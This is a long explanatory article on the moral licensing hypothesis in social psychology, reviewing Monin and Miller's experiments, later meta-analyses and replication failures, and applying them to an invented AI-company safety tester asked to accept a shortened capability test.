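# Moral licensing: do past good deeds make people readier to accept later compromises?

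## What is moral licensing, and why might it matter for people who stay to make an AI company safer?

Moral licensing is the hypothesis in social psychology that people who have done something good feel freer to do something worse than they otherwise would. Monin and Miller began the experimental work in 2001 with studies of prejudice in hiring, and psychologists have since looked for the effect in charitable giving, cheating, shopping and environmental behaviour. The findings are contested because other teams failed to replicate several well-known results. The hypothesis is relevant to people who take jobs at AI companies to make those companies safer, because their work involves both winning improvements and accepting compromises.

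In an invented example, Judith works on safety testing at a company that builds large AI models. Last year she pressed for a rule requiring a six-week test for dangerous capabilities before any new model goes out, and after months of argument management adopted it. Now a competitor has announced a launch date, and the head of product asks Judith to accept a two-week test for the next model. She thinks two weeks is too short, and she could refuse or take the matter to the board, but she agrees.

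The licensing hypothesis is that Judith's win last year makes her more likely to agree to this request than she would have been without the win. In symbols, P(accept | win) > P(accept | no win), where only the win differs between the two cases.

The second half of that comparison is easy to overlook. What Judith did over the two years fits several explanations equally well. Winning the rule may have made her readier to compromise. She may simply be someone who bargains, which could explain both how she got the rule and why she gave part of it up. The commercial pressure this year may be so strong that almost anyone in her position would have agreed. And a person who does something unusually good one year will, on average, do something more ordinary the next, because luck and circumstances helped make the first year unusual.

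So we have to compare Judith with a second Judith who lacks the record. Without her win, the company might have no six-week test to shorten, so we can imagine that a colleague who has since left fought for the rule and the second Judith inherited it. She holds the same views, answers to the same manager and hears the same proposal. If she would have been less likely to agree than the first Judith, the win licensed the concession. If she would have been just as likely, the win made no difference, and if she would have been more likely, the win made the first Judith more resistant.

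The direction of the effect matters a good deal for people who justify staying at such a company by the influence it gives them. They can point to their wins as evidence that staying works. But if wins make later concessions more likely, counting the wins overstates what an insider achieves, because some of the harm comes from later decisions that nobody connects with them. The count understates the achievement if wins make later concessions less likely. Licensing is a claim about Judith's motives, and she may still have chosen well, since two weeks might turn out to be enough.

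### Licensing, consistency and compensation

The most widely used definition comes from *Moral Self-Licensing*, Merritt, Effron and Monin's (2010) review of the first decade of research. They define moral licensing as past good deeds freeing people to do immoral or dubious things, "behaviors that they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral". The word "otherwise" implies a comparison with what people would have done without the good deeds. It also implies that they had some reluctance for the good deeds to remove. If Judith had never minded short tests, her win could not have licensed her to accept them.

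Shorter definitions tend to drop the comparison. Rotella, Jung and colleagues write in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, a synthesis of 115 experiments, that licensing occurs when someone who first behaves morally then acts less morally. Taken literally, that definition would count the first Judith as a case of licensing no matter what the second Judith would have done. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, quotes a stricter definition from the psychologists Mullen and Monin, in which licensing occurs when "a positive initial behavior yields less positive target behavior than a neutral baseline condition". The "target behavior" is the later act, which researchers measure.

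"Less positive" can mean doing more of something bad, such as cheating, or less of something good, such as giving to charity. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) counts both as licensing. An insider's concession can take either form. Judith might sign a document approving the two-week test, or she might only fail to raise an objection that she would once have raised.

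Licensing is one of four patterns that can link an earlier act to a later one. Ferguson and colleagues sort them by whether the first act was good or bad and by whether the later behaviour is better or worse than that of a control group. Applied to Judith, with the inherited-rule version of her as the control, the patterns look like this:

| First act | Later behaviour, against the control | Name | Judith's case |
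|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Worse | Moral licensing | Having won the rule, she is readier to accept the short test |
| Good | Better | Moral consistency | Having won the rule, she is less ready to accept the short test |
| Bad | Better | Moral compensation | Having waved through a rushed release last year, she is less ready to accept the short test |
| Bad | Worse | Negative consistency | Having waved through a rushed release last year, she is readier to accept the short test |

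Compensation is doing good after doing wrong. Many psychologists call it moral cleansing. Some of them treat licensing and compensation as parts of one balancing process, in which people move back towards a level of goodness they find comfortable, but a person could show either one without the other.

Licensing is in some ways surprising, because the more familiar idea is that people act consistently with what they have done before. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, point out that several established theories lead one to expect consistency. Self-perception theory holds that people infer what they are like from what they have done. Judith would look back at the fight over the testing rule, conclude that she is someone who protects safety tests, and keep protecting them. The foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to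 a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, also suggests consistency. Psychologists who believe in licensing therefore have to explain why a good deed sometimes makes people readier to act badly and sometimes makes them more likely to do good again. They explain licensing in two main ways. Good deeds may build up credit that people can spend on acts they know to be wrong, or they may serve as credentials that make a doubtful act look innocent.

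The good deed also needs defining. Blanken and colleagues count good intentions as well as completed acts. Judith has both, since she joined the company to make it safer and then won the rule, and either might license a later compromise. Blanken and colleagues exclude a broader kind of licence that comes from who a person is, as when members of a minority group feel free to criticise that group. Judith's job title could give her a comparable licence. As head of safety testing, she might feel entitled to approve a short test even if she had never won anything, but that would not be moral licensing in their sense. The hypothesis about insiders is narrower. It treats the win as the good deed and concerns what the win adds for a person who already has the job and the good intentions.

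### The two-task experiment

Nobody can observe Judith's year both with and without the win, so experimenters compare two groups of people instead. They assign participants at random, so that the groups start out alike on average in temperament and opinions, and then have one group do or recall a good deed first.

The standard experiment has two tasks. In the first, researchers have one group do, recall or imagine a good deed, while a control group does a similar task with no moral content. In the second, everyone gets the same opportunity to behave well or badly, and the researchers compare the groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers attribute the difference to the first task.

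In a 2006 experiment described by Merritt and colleagues, Khan and Dhar tested the effect of imagining a good deed. They paid participants two dollars to picture themselves in various activities, which for one group included agreeing to help another student for a few hours. The control group pictured nothing generous. The researchers then asked everyone whether they would give some of their pay to charity. The people who had imagined helping gave less than the controls, which is the licensing pattern, whereas giving more would have been consistency.

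The experimental design has two features that Judith's situation lacks. First, experimenters try to keep the good deed from revealing who is good. Monin and Miller, for example, set up a first task in which nearly everyone who had the chance to act well took it. If only the more principled participants had done so, the researchers would have been comparing principled people with everybody else. At an AI company, the people who secure safety improvements are the ones who fight for them, and they probably differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Second, researchers often disguise the connection between the two tasks by presenting them as separate studies run in the same session, or by telling participants that the first task concerns something else, such as handwriting. Judith's two decisions concern the same rule, and everyone involved knows it.

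Studies of moral licensing need a neutral control group to distinguish licensing from compensation. Suppose a researcher finds that people who have just recalled a good deed give less to charity than people who have just recalled a misdeed. This could be licensing, but it could equally be compensation, with the good-deed group giving as usual and the misdeed group giving extra to make amends. The researcher can't tell which from these two groups alone. A third group that recalls something neutral gives the researcher a baseline to compare each of the others with.

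In the last of three studies reported in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2014), 940 Americans wrote a short story about themselves using nine positive words, nine negative words or nine neutral ones. They then said how much of a possible ten-dollar bonus they would give to charity. The positive group offered less than the negative group, and the difference was statistically significant. If the study had included only those two groups, the result would have looked like licensing. But the positive group offered no less than the neutral group, and the negative group offered more than either, so the study found compensation rather than licensing.

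In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015), Mullen and Monin criticize many studies for leaving out the neutral group, because without that baseline it is unclear whether anyone in them showed licensing. They call these "donut" designs. It is harder to say how much this omission has affected the results. Blanken and colleagues found no reliable difference in the average effect between experiments with neutral controls and experiments with negative ones. But they were comparing different experiments by different teams, so their finding can't show whether licensing occurred in any particular study with only two groups.

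Comparing insiders with one another runs into the same problem. Suppose Judith accepts the two-week test and a colleague at another company refuses one. If the colleague approved a hurried release last year and has regretted it since, that remorse, rather than Judith's win, may explain the whole difference between them.

### Effect size and publication bias

Experimenters measure later behaviour in dollars, hours, percentages or points on a questionnaire. To put such results on one scale they use an effect size, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. Where higher scores mean better behaviour, the formula for licensing is

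d = (control average − licensed average) / standard deviation

so that a positive d means licensing and a negative d means consistency. Some researchers report Hedges' g, which is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

Blanken and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations from 91 comparisons between a licensed group and a control group. If the control group gave an average of $5.00 to charity, and the standard deviation in each group was $3, an effect of that size would mean the licensed group gave 93 cents less, or $4.07. Later analysts have argued that the true effect is much smaller and may be zero.

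A d of 0.31 means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the licensed person will have behaved worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing had no effect. This assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. The difference between two randomly drawn people then averages 0.31 standard deviations, and it has a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) because both people vary. Dividing 0.31 by 1.41 gives 0.22, and 59% of a standard bell curve lies below 0.22.

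In the other 41% of pairs, the licensed person behaves better than the control. An effect of this size would therefore help little in predicting what any one insider will do, although it could matter across hundreds of decisions. The chance that Judith accepts the short test depends mostly on how strong the pressure is and how much she objects to begin with, so the 59% is not an estimate of it.

Publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than null ones, can inflate an average effect size. Blanken and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. A study with 20 or 30 per group will usually miss an effect of that size, and when it does find one, chance has generally made the effect look larger than it is. If only the studies that find the effect are published,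 the published average will be too high, even if all the researchers are honest.

One remedy is the registered report. Researchers send a journal their question, method and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers judge the plan, and if they approve it, the journal commits to publishing the result, whatever it is. Null results are then published as readily as positive ones, and researchers can no longer look at the data and then pick whichever analysis produces an effect.

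## What did Monin and Miller find?

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, reported three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In each, they gave some participants a chance to show that they were not prejudiced, then asked everyone whether a particular job suited a man better than a woman, or a white person better than a Black person. Those given the chance leaned further towards the man or the white person.

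The idea grew out of earlier research on motives that people prefer to hide. In a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, participants chose between two seats, each in front of a screen, one beside a disabled person and the other beside someone without a disability. They seemed comfortable avoiding the disabled person only when the screens showed different films, because they could then attribute their choice to taste in films. Monin and Miller proposed that a good record could serve the same purpose as the choice of films. A man who has shown that he is not sexist has less reason to fear that favouring a male candidate will look sexist to others or to himself. They called such a record moral credentials.

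Earlier experimenters had mostly studied people who felt prejudiced. In 1973 Dutton and Lake gave students false readings suggesting that pictures of interracial couples disturbed them, and those students compensated by later giving more money to a Black panhandler. Monin and Miller wanted to know what happens when people have just given themselves evidence that they are not prejudiced.

### Study 1: rejecting sexist statements

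A female experimenter approached students on campus with an anonymous two-page survey, and 200 of them completed it. Sixty students judged whether five statements about women were right or wrong, among them "Most women are not really smart". Another 59 judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which makes them harder to reject. The remaining 81 judged no statements, as a baseline. As Monin and Miller intended, students rejected more of the five "most" statements (4.15 on average) than of the five "some" statements (2.49).

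Everyone then imagined managing a small cement company in New Jersey. The company needed a representative to visit building sites, bargain hard with foremen and contractors, and show confidence about technical matters. Did this job suit one gender better than the other? Students answered on a seven-point scale, on which 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant that the job suited a man. Their average answers were:

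| | Judged "most" statements | Judged "some" statements | Judged no statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Men | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Women | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The three groups differed by more than chance would produce, but the difference came entirely from the men. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), which later repeated the experiment, put the effect among men at 0.87 standard deviations against the "some" group and 0.61 against the baseline. Both figures are far above the average of 0.31 that Blanken and colleagues calculated for the whole field, but both rest on only 30 men who judged the "most" statements.

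Men in the "most" group favoured a man for the cement job more than the "some" group did, and also more than men who had judged no statements. The "some" group had rejected only about half of the sexist statements, so they might have favoured a man less to make up for it. But that can't explain why the "most" group favoured a man more than the men who had judged no statements.

Monin and Miller had not expected the sexes to differ. In *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), Monin repeated that the theory had predicted only an overall effect of credentials. Monin and Miller's explanation is that the "most" statements insulted the women, who then stuck defensively to the egalitarian answer. Some women did say that the statements annoyed them. But the explanation came after the results, and an effect that appears in only half of the sample needs a second experiment to support it.

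Another possible explanation was that reading the statements had made the men more sexist. People who hear others condone prejudice sometimes become more prejudiced, and the "most" statements were more offensive. To check this, Monin and Miller asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous each statement was, without judging it right or wrong. If exposure explained the result, the men who read the "most" versions should again have favoured a man more, but they did not. Monin and Miller conclude that reading alone had no effect. Their statistics imply that these men leaned the other way, because pooling their results with those of the original 56 men left no significant difference between the two wordings. With only about twenty readers for each wording, that reversal may be due to chance, but it does not support the exposure explanation.

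### Study 2: hiring the best applicant

The second experiment, with 132 students, used a good deed closer to working life. Participants chose one of five applicants for a starting position at a consulting firm, based on each applicant's photograph, name, college, degree subject and grades. One applicant was clearly the strongest. This applicant was a white woman for some participants, a Black man for others, and a white man for the control group. The other four applicants were always white men.

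Participants who had seen the female star, and their controls, then answered the question about the cement job. Those who had seen the Black star, and their controls, read about a police chief in a small rural town. His officers told racist jokes, and a Black patrolman had quit within a year, complaining of hostile working conditions. The chief, who had to recruit a new officer, wanted to change attitudes in the force but also avoid unrest. These participants said whether the job suited one ethnicity better, on a scale like the one in Study 1.

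Participants who had met a female or Black star averaged 4.8, and the controls averaged 4.4. Monin and Miller's test result corresponds to a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. The effect was similar for sexism and racism, and this time both women and men showed it, which fits the suggestion that the insulting statements had caused the odd result in Study 1.

Twenty-two of the 132 participants passed over the star applicant and so didn't do the good deed. When Monin and Miller excluded them, the gap widened to 4.9 against 4.3. They were right to analyze everyone first, because excluding people for the choices they made leaves the groups less comparable.

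Participants who had given one job to a woman may have felt that, in fairness, the next should go to a man. Monin and Miller reply that the controls, who had just picked a man, should then have favoured a woman for the cement job, which they did not. This is only partly convincing, because the controls had chosen from five white men and so had not passed over a woman. Study 1 provides a better reply, because its participants had earlier rejected statements rather than chosen someone for a job.

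Monin and Miller also ran the police version with another 191 people, which they report briefly in their closing discussion. At the start of the semester, these participants had filled in questionnaires about why they avoided prejudice. Some people believe it is wrong, some fear disapproval, and many have both reasons. Monin and Miller suspected that these motives would matter more than how prejudiced a person was. Credentials again made participants readier to favour a white officer, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 2,000 tries. But the effect was about equally strong whatever the participants' motives, which suggests that sincerely believing prejudice is wrong did not protect people from it.

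### Study 3: a new audience

When the head of product asks Judith to accept the shorter test, he knows that she fought for the longer one and won. Suppose the request came from someone who had never heard of her win. The win would still make her readier to agree if the licence comes from having proved her goodness to herself, as the self-image explanation holds, but not if it comes from having shown her goodness to others, as the reputation explanation holds.

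Participants in the first two studies answered anonymously and in writing, which gives some support to the self-image explanation. But the same experimenter would read both of their answers, and they may have cared what she thought. In Study 3, Monin and Miller therefore changed the audience between the tasks for one group. They reused the consulting and police tasks from Study 2 and, after exclusions, had 30 participants in three groups. Two groups completed both tasks for the same experimenter, one with a Black star applicant in the consulting task and the other, the control group, with a white one. The third group also had a Black star, but after the first task a second experimenter interrupted with his own questionnaire, which contained the police question. These participants believed he would know nothing of their earlier choice.

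The controls averaged 4.2. Participants with credentials averaged 4.9 when the audience stayed the same and 4.8 when it changed. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work even when others don't know about them, and that they serve at least partly to reassure people about themselves.

About ten people per group cannot settle this. The reported tests imply that answers within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 points. The uncertainty in a difference between two averages of ten people each, which statisticians call its standard error, is then

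√(0.75²/10 + 0.75²/10) ≈ 0.34 points

The difference between the old and the new audience was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8 (about two standard errors, or 0.7 points, to either side). The entire credentials effect with an unchanged audience was 0.7 points, so the results are compatible with the audience accounting for none of the effect or all of it.

If the audience accounted for half of the effect, or 0.35 points, an experiment of this size would have detected that about one time in six. Monin and Miller would have needed just over 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison that matters most for the self-image explanation, between participants with a new audience and those without credentials, has the same weakness. The difference was 0.6 points, give or take 0.7, so the interval just includes zero.

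Monin and Miller tested the idea that credentials work only when the audience knows about them, and found no significant support for it. Their sample was small, so this null result is only weak evidence against the idea. Rotella and colleagues later examined the question across many more experiments.

### What the answers measure

All the averages in these studies lie between 4.2 and 5.1, on a scale where 4 means no preference. Even with credentials, participants typically went no more than about one point past neutral, and the credentials shifted their answers by 0.4 to 0.7 points. The company or police force in the question was also imaginary, so their answers didn't affect anyone's job.

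The shift may not have been a moral decline. Monin and Miller wrote both scenarios so that participants would have a respectable reason to favour the man or the white candidate. A participant might, for example, sincerely worry that a Black recruit would suffer in that police unit. Monin and Miller describe credentials as freeing people to answer more honestly. They also call credentials ambivalent, because people of goodwill can use them to speak without constant fear of being misunderstood, while bigots can use them in the hope of getting away with discrimination. We can't tell these two uses apart from the average answer.

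Researchers planning to repeat Study 2 raised a further problem with the scale in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185*. The original analysis assumed that answers become steadily less moral from one end of the scale to the other, so that favouring a woman counts as more moral than having no preference. But the average rises by 0.4 if four in ten people move up one step, whether they move from neutral to favouring the man, as the licensing hypothesis predicts, or from favouring the woman to neutral, which is hard to fault. The researchers therefore planned to analyse their data both with and without the participants who favoured women or Black candidates.

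The experiments measure how ready people are to express a preference that could look prejudiced, which is quite different from doing something they believe is wrong. Judith's case is harder in this respect because she thinks two weeks is too short.

### When a good record frees people and when it binds them

Monin and Miller limited their claim in a way that later summaries often omit. In their account, credentials reduce the fear that holds back people who already have some inclination to favour the man or the white candidate, but do not create that inclination. Similarly, Judith's win would make it easier for her to shorten the test, but her reason for doing so would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the launch date or her wish to stay on good terms with the head of product.

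The deed that earns the credentials can be very small. Choosing the best-qualified applicant reveals almost nothing about a person's attitude to women, because choosing anyone else would be foolish. Yet participants behaved as though the choice had proved they were not prejudiced. Monin and Miller compare this with tokenism, in which an organisation advertises its few minority hires as proof that it treats everyone equally. They write that people treat "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as though it demonstrated a mountain of virtue. If they are right, even a minor safety win for which the company gave up nothing might be enough to make an insider feel licensed.

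They also had to reconcile their results with the foot-in-the-door effect. In Freedman and Fraser's classic 1966 experiment, people who had answered a short telephone survey about household products were later more willing to let five men inspect their home for two hours. Monin and Miller point out that both effects depend on what people conclude about themselves from their first act, which makes it puzzling that the results go in opposite directions.

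Monin and Miller argue that whether a good deed leads to another or excuses a lapse depends on which act changes the meaning of the other. If someone helps with a small request and then refuses a big one, the refusal could make them look like a person who helps only when it is easy. They agree to the big request to avoid spoiling the earlier good deed. In the hiring experiments, choosing a woman first makes a later preference for a man look innocent, because people assume that they are consistent and interpret a doubtful act in the light of a clear one.

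Licensing works only if the later act is open to interpretation. Monin and Miller say that a nonsexist act does not allow people to be openly sexist "with impunity". They predict that the more clearly sexist the second act is, the more an earlier nonsexist act will hold people back from it. They predict the reverse for the foot-in-the-door effect. If the second request came from a cause of doubtful merit, people who had already helped once might be readier to refuse, since nobody could call them unhelpful.

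Monin and Miller tested neither prediction. The second act was ambiguous in all three experiments, so they couldn't show whether people would have behaved consistently if that act had been clear.

On this account, whether Judith agrees depends on how she sees the two-week test. If she can regard it as a judgement call that careful people disagree about, she can take her record as evidence that she is careful and see agreeing as pragmatic. If she sees it as abandoning the rule she fought for, agreeing would make last year's fight look insincere, so her record gives her a reason to refuse.

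## Why would a good deed free someone to do worse, and when would it do the opposite?

Judith may agree to the two-week test because her record persuades her that a careful person could accept it. This is Monin and Miller's explanation, called moral credentials. Or she may still think two weeks is too short but agree because she feels last year's fight earned her some leeway. Psychologists call this explanation moral credits. The two explanations differ in which concessions a win makes easier and how many it can cover.

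### Credits and credentials

The credits account goes back to the psychologist Nisan, who proposed around 1990 that people keep a moral balance. Merritt and colleagues compare this balance to a bank account. A good deed raises a person's opinion of her own goodness above the level she needs to feel comfortable. When tempted, she recognises that giving in would be wrong, but she can give in and still think well enough of herself. The lapse uses up some of the surplus, and once the surplus is gone she is as restrained as before.

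Suppose Judith starts at her comfortable level, her win adds w to the balance, and each concession costs her c. She can then make n concessions only while

n × c ≤ w

Nobody has measured w or c, but the account's inequality implies that a big win should permit more compromise than a small one, and that the licence should run out.

On the credentials account, a good deed is evidence about character. Merritt and colleagues give the example of someone who fires a Black employee, either out of racism or because the employee is bad at the job. If that person has treated Black colleagues fairly in the past, racism seems a less likely motive and the firing looks legitimate. Because it no longer seems wrong, it doesn't damage the person's self-image. The same record can make any number of later acts look legitimate, as long as each has a respectable explanation.

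Merritt and colleagues suggest two ways to tell the accounts apart. One is to ask people how bad the later act is. If credits are at work, people with and without a licence should judge it equally bad and differ only in how comfortable they feel doing it, whereas if credentials are at work, the licensed group should think it less bad. The other is to check whether the licence runs out and whether people feel worse about themselves afterwards, since only the credits account predicts these effects.

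The accounts also differ over the domain of the later act, meaning the area of morality it belongs to, such as racial equality or honesty about money. A record of fairness to Black colleagues can't make theft look innocent, so credentials should work only within one domain. Credits should work across domains. Nisan's early version set no limit on what a surplus could buy, but Miller and Effron (2010), in *Psychological License*, treated a licence as the feeling that one can act without discrediting oneself, and a person who looks like a hypocrite is discredited. Later versions of the credits account therefore make an exception for acts that are plainly wrong and in the same domain as the good deed. Ferguson and colleagues set out the resulting predictions, which come to this:

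| Later act | Credits (later version) | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful, same domain | Licence | Licence |
| Doubtful, different domain | Licence | No licence |
| Plainly wrong, different domain | Licence | No licence |
| Plainly wrong, same domain | No licence | No licence |

The suggestion that insiders feel they have earned the right to accept concessions is a claim about moral credits, because it assumes they know they are giving up something they should have kept. Monin and Miller designed their experiments to show moral credentials, and gave participants a respectable reason for the answer that might look prejudiced. Their results therefore offer little support for the idea that people feel they have earned moral credit.

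The table also shows that Judith's agreement is hard to attribute to a felt credit, because her win and her concession are both about testing and so belong to the same domain. If she sees the short test as plainly wrong, the later credits account predicts no licence. If she sees it as merely doubtful, credentials would explain her agreement just as well. A felt credit would be the distinctive explanation only if Nisan's unrestricted version is right, or if the concession were in a different domain, such as overlooking a colleague's padded expenses.

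The best-known evidence for credits crosses domains. In a 2010 experiment by Mazar and Zhong, 81 people shopped in an online store that stocked either mostly environmentally friendly products or mostly conventional ones. The green shoppers were then more likely to lie for money about their performance on a task, and they took more cash than they had won. Theft is hard to reinterpret as innocent, so credentials can't easily explain this. But another team later failed to replicate the result.

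*Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) compares the two accounts most directly, by asking participants to judge other people's misdeeds. In one scenario, an executive promoted five white employees and passed over two Black ones. In the blatant version, he thought African Americans made poor managers; in the ambiguous version, he had considered only competence. A good record softened participants' judgements unless the misdeed was both blatant and in the same domain as the record, which for this executive meant having fought to recruit minorities. When the act was ambiguous and in the same domain, participants excused him because they no longer saw discrimination, which fits the credentials account. When the act was in a different domain from his record, they excused him but still called it wrong, which fits the credits account. However, people may excuse an executive in a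 story more or less readily than they excuse themselves.

Merritt and colleagues think both processes occur, but in different situations. They acknowledged in 2010 that most of the data fitted either account.

### Whom does the licence have to convince?

Credits and credentials could each work by reassuring the person or by reassuring others. Monin and Miller's third experiment was too small to tell which. Khan and Dhar's 2006 experiments on shopping give some support to the idea that people are reassuring themselves. People who had imagined doing volunteer work were more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over something useful, such as a vacuum cleaner. They also rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect on their choices. But Khan and Dhar varied only what people imagined, not how they saw themselves, so something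 else the exercise changed could have affected both the ratings and the choices.

Experiments that vary the audience have produced conflicting results. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Kristofferson and colleagues in which licensing appeared only when both acts were public, while a private good deed led people to behave consistently with it. In the same year, Greene and Low found licensing only when they described the later act as private. Rotella and colleagues pooled many more experiments and found strong support for licensing only when other people were watching, which favours the reputation explanation.

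Even when licensing happens in private, concern for reputation could still play a part. Merritt and colleagues point out that people who are alone may still imagine what others would say if they knew. Judith could agree to the short test in a confidential email and reassure herself by imagining how she would defend herself if the email leaked.

A reputation only helps if other people accept it, and those who stand to lose seem less willing to. Merritt and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Krumm and Corning in which participants read about people who had treated gay men or lesbians in possibly discriminatory ways, such as refusing a couple a loan. Heterosexual participants saw less discrimination when the person had a supportive record, such as attending a gay rights parade, but gay participants gave that record less weight. In 2009 Czopp found that when a white speaker introduced a remark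 about African Americans with "I'm not racist or anything, but", Black participants thought him more racist, while white participants thought him marginally less so. By analogy, Judith's record might reassure the product team about the short test but do little for people who fear what the model could do.

### Planned, forgone, borrowed and inflated good deeds

An insider can get her sense of having done good from her own past wins, but also from planning to do good later or thinking of the harm she has prevented. Researchers have tested five such extensions of the licensing hypothesis. No independent replication of any of the five has turned up so far, although a fuller search might find one.

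**Good deeds merely planned.** Judith might accept the short test now and promise herself to fight harder over the next model. Cascio and Plant (2015), in *Prospective moral licensing*, tested whether such plans license people in four studies, whose sizes and effects Blanken and colleagues list. In three of them, participants said whether they would take part in a Red Cross fundraiser that involved skipping a meal, and in the other whether they would give blood. People who anticipated the good deed then showed more racial bias than controls:

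| Planned deed | Later measure | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser | Preference for a white person in a hiring scenario | 86 | 0.54 |
| Fundraiser | Preference for a white person in a hiring scenario | 51 | 0.66 |
| Giving blood | Openly racist attitudes | 54 | 1.26 |
| Fundraiser | Stereotypes about Black people | 74 | 0.60 |

Cascio and Plant attribute the effect to moral credits because plans to do good licensed overt prejudice as well as ambiguous choices. The openly racist items included not wanting Black people to live in one's apartment building. This is the evidence closest to a felt credit, and it would be important if it held up.

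The results look almost too consistent for experiments of this size. If the true effect were 0.31, the average that Blanken and colleagues found for the whole field, the four studies would have had about a 30%, 19%, 20% and 26% chance of a significant result, and about a 0.3% chance of all succeeding. Either planning a good deed licenses people much more strongly than completing one usually does, or chance and selective reporting have inflated the effects. Another team, Khan and Dhar, had found something similar in 2007, when people more often chose a lowbrow film, such as *Ocean's Eleven* rather than *Schindler's List*, if they expected to choose another film a week later. But choosing a lowbrow film is very different from expressing racism.

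**Wrongs one could have done.** Judith might also reason that without her there would have been no test. Effron, Miller and Monin (2012), in *Inventing racist roads not taken*, ran six experiments on this kind of thought. In the third, participants accused a white suspect of a crime, and some of them could have accused a Black suspect instead. Those who had passed up this racist alternative were later more likely to favour white people in decisions about hiring and money.

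Blanken and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.25 from 157 participants, which would not be statistically significant by itself. *The immoral road not taken*, the Stanford dissertation behind this work, reports the hiring effect only for participants with relatively prejudiced attitudes. If that is right, passing up a chance to do wrong may license people who already lean towards the later act, as Monin and Miller supposed credentials do.

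The other half of the 2012 paper is more troubling for anyone who judges herself by the harm she has averted. When the researchers made white participants feel insecure about being non-racist, the participants remembered an earlier task as having given them more chances to be racist. They overestimated how many Black people they had seen in it and recalled individual faces as more stereotypically Black. An insider can't observe what her company would have done without her, so she has even more room to exaggerate the harm she has averted. *The unhealthy road not taken* (2013) extended the idea to dieting. Dieters who thought about unhealthy things they might have done expressed weaker intentions to lose weight. The same three researchers conducted this work, so it isn't an independent replication.

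**Good deeds of one's group.** Kouchaki (2011), in *Vicarious Moral Licensing*, reported five studies in which people became readier to express prejudice after learning that members of their group had behaved without prejudice. If this holds for companies, Judith's win could license colleagues who did not help to secure it. The second Judith, who inherited her rule from a colleague who fought for it, might likewise be licensed by that colleague's win. Comparing the two Judiths would then measure only the added effect of winning the rule personally, and would understate the total effect of the win.

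**Credentials sought in advance.** Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that expecting a lapse can also lead people to do a good deed first. In an early version of one study, participants considered a Black and a white job applicant, knowing that they would have to choose between them the next day. They then judged whether five ambiguous incidents were racist, such as a police officer stopping a Black man who matched a suspect's description. Participants called more of the incidents racist when the white applicant was better qualified, which meant they would probably have to reject the Black applicant.

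The paper reports three studies of such behaviour and a follow-up, in which the chance to earn credentials this way led people to favour a white person over a Black one. Blanken and colleagues list that licensing effect as 0.48, from 70 participants. Bradley, King and Hebl, a different team, obtained a related result in 2009, though with a different task. Participants who knew they would have to write an essay against affirmative action for Hispanics more often chose to describe an experience with a Hispanic friend rather than an acquaintance.

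If insiders do the same, their records will be hard to interpret. Suppose Judith had seen the rushed launch coming and first pushed for some visible safety measure to protect her reputation. The win would come before the concession, as it would under the licensing hypothesis, but she would have sought the win because she expected to concede.

Effron (2014), in *Making mountains of morality from molehills of virtue*, reported seven studies of how much people think their good deeds prove. When Effron led White participants to worry that their future behaviour might seem racist, they overestimated how much an earlier decision would convince an observer that they were not prejudiced. They needed some evidence of virtue to do this, but weak evidence had the same effect as strong evidence. Observers saw people who overestimated their credentials in this way as more prejudiced.

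Effron found the same inflation with charitable giving, mainly among people who cared most about being moral. Insiders who joined a company for ethical reasons might therefore be especially likely to overrate a small win just before a compromise. But Effron measured people's beliefs about their record, and the studies do not show that people who overrate their record go on to behave worse.

Effron and Conway (2015), in *When virtue leads to villainy*, conclude that planning to do good, reflecting on forgone wrongs and seeing one's group do good can each license worse behaviour. Effron is also an author of three of the five papers described here, including the one on forgone wrongs. This makes replication by other teams more important, though it is no reason to distrust the papers.

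### When does a good deed lead to another?

Mullen and Monin conclude in their review that people tend to keep behaving well after a good deed when they think abstractly about how it reflects their values, and to license themselves to do worse when they think concretely about what they have achieved. They expect that even concrete thinking will not license an act that blatantly threatens an identity the person cherishes.

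Conway and Peetz (2012), in *When does feeling moral actually make you a better person?*, provided much of the evidence on abstract thinking. They reasoned that people remember recent deeds in concrete detail and distant ones more abstractly, so distant deeds should encourage consistency. In their third study, participants thought about either concrete moral actions or abstract moral traits, then said how much of a possible prize they would give to charity. Blanken and colleagues calculate that people who thought about good actions offered 0.79 standard deviations less than people who thought about bad ones. For traits the difference was zero, which shows that licensing disappeared but not that people became consistent. The comparison groups had thought about their own bad behaviour, so the 0.79 difference may reflect people making up for that behaviour rather than licensing. Rotella and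 Barclay later failed to replicate Conway and Peetz's finding about donations.

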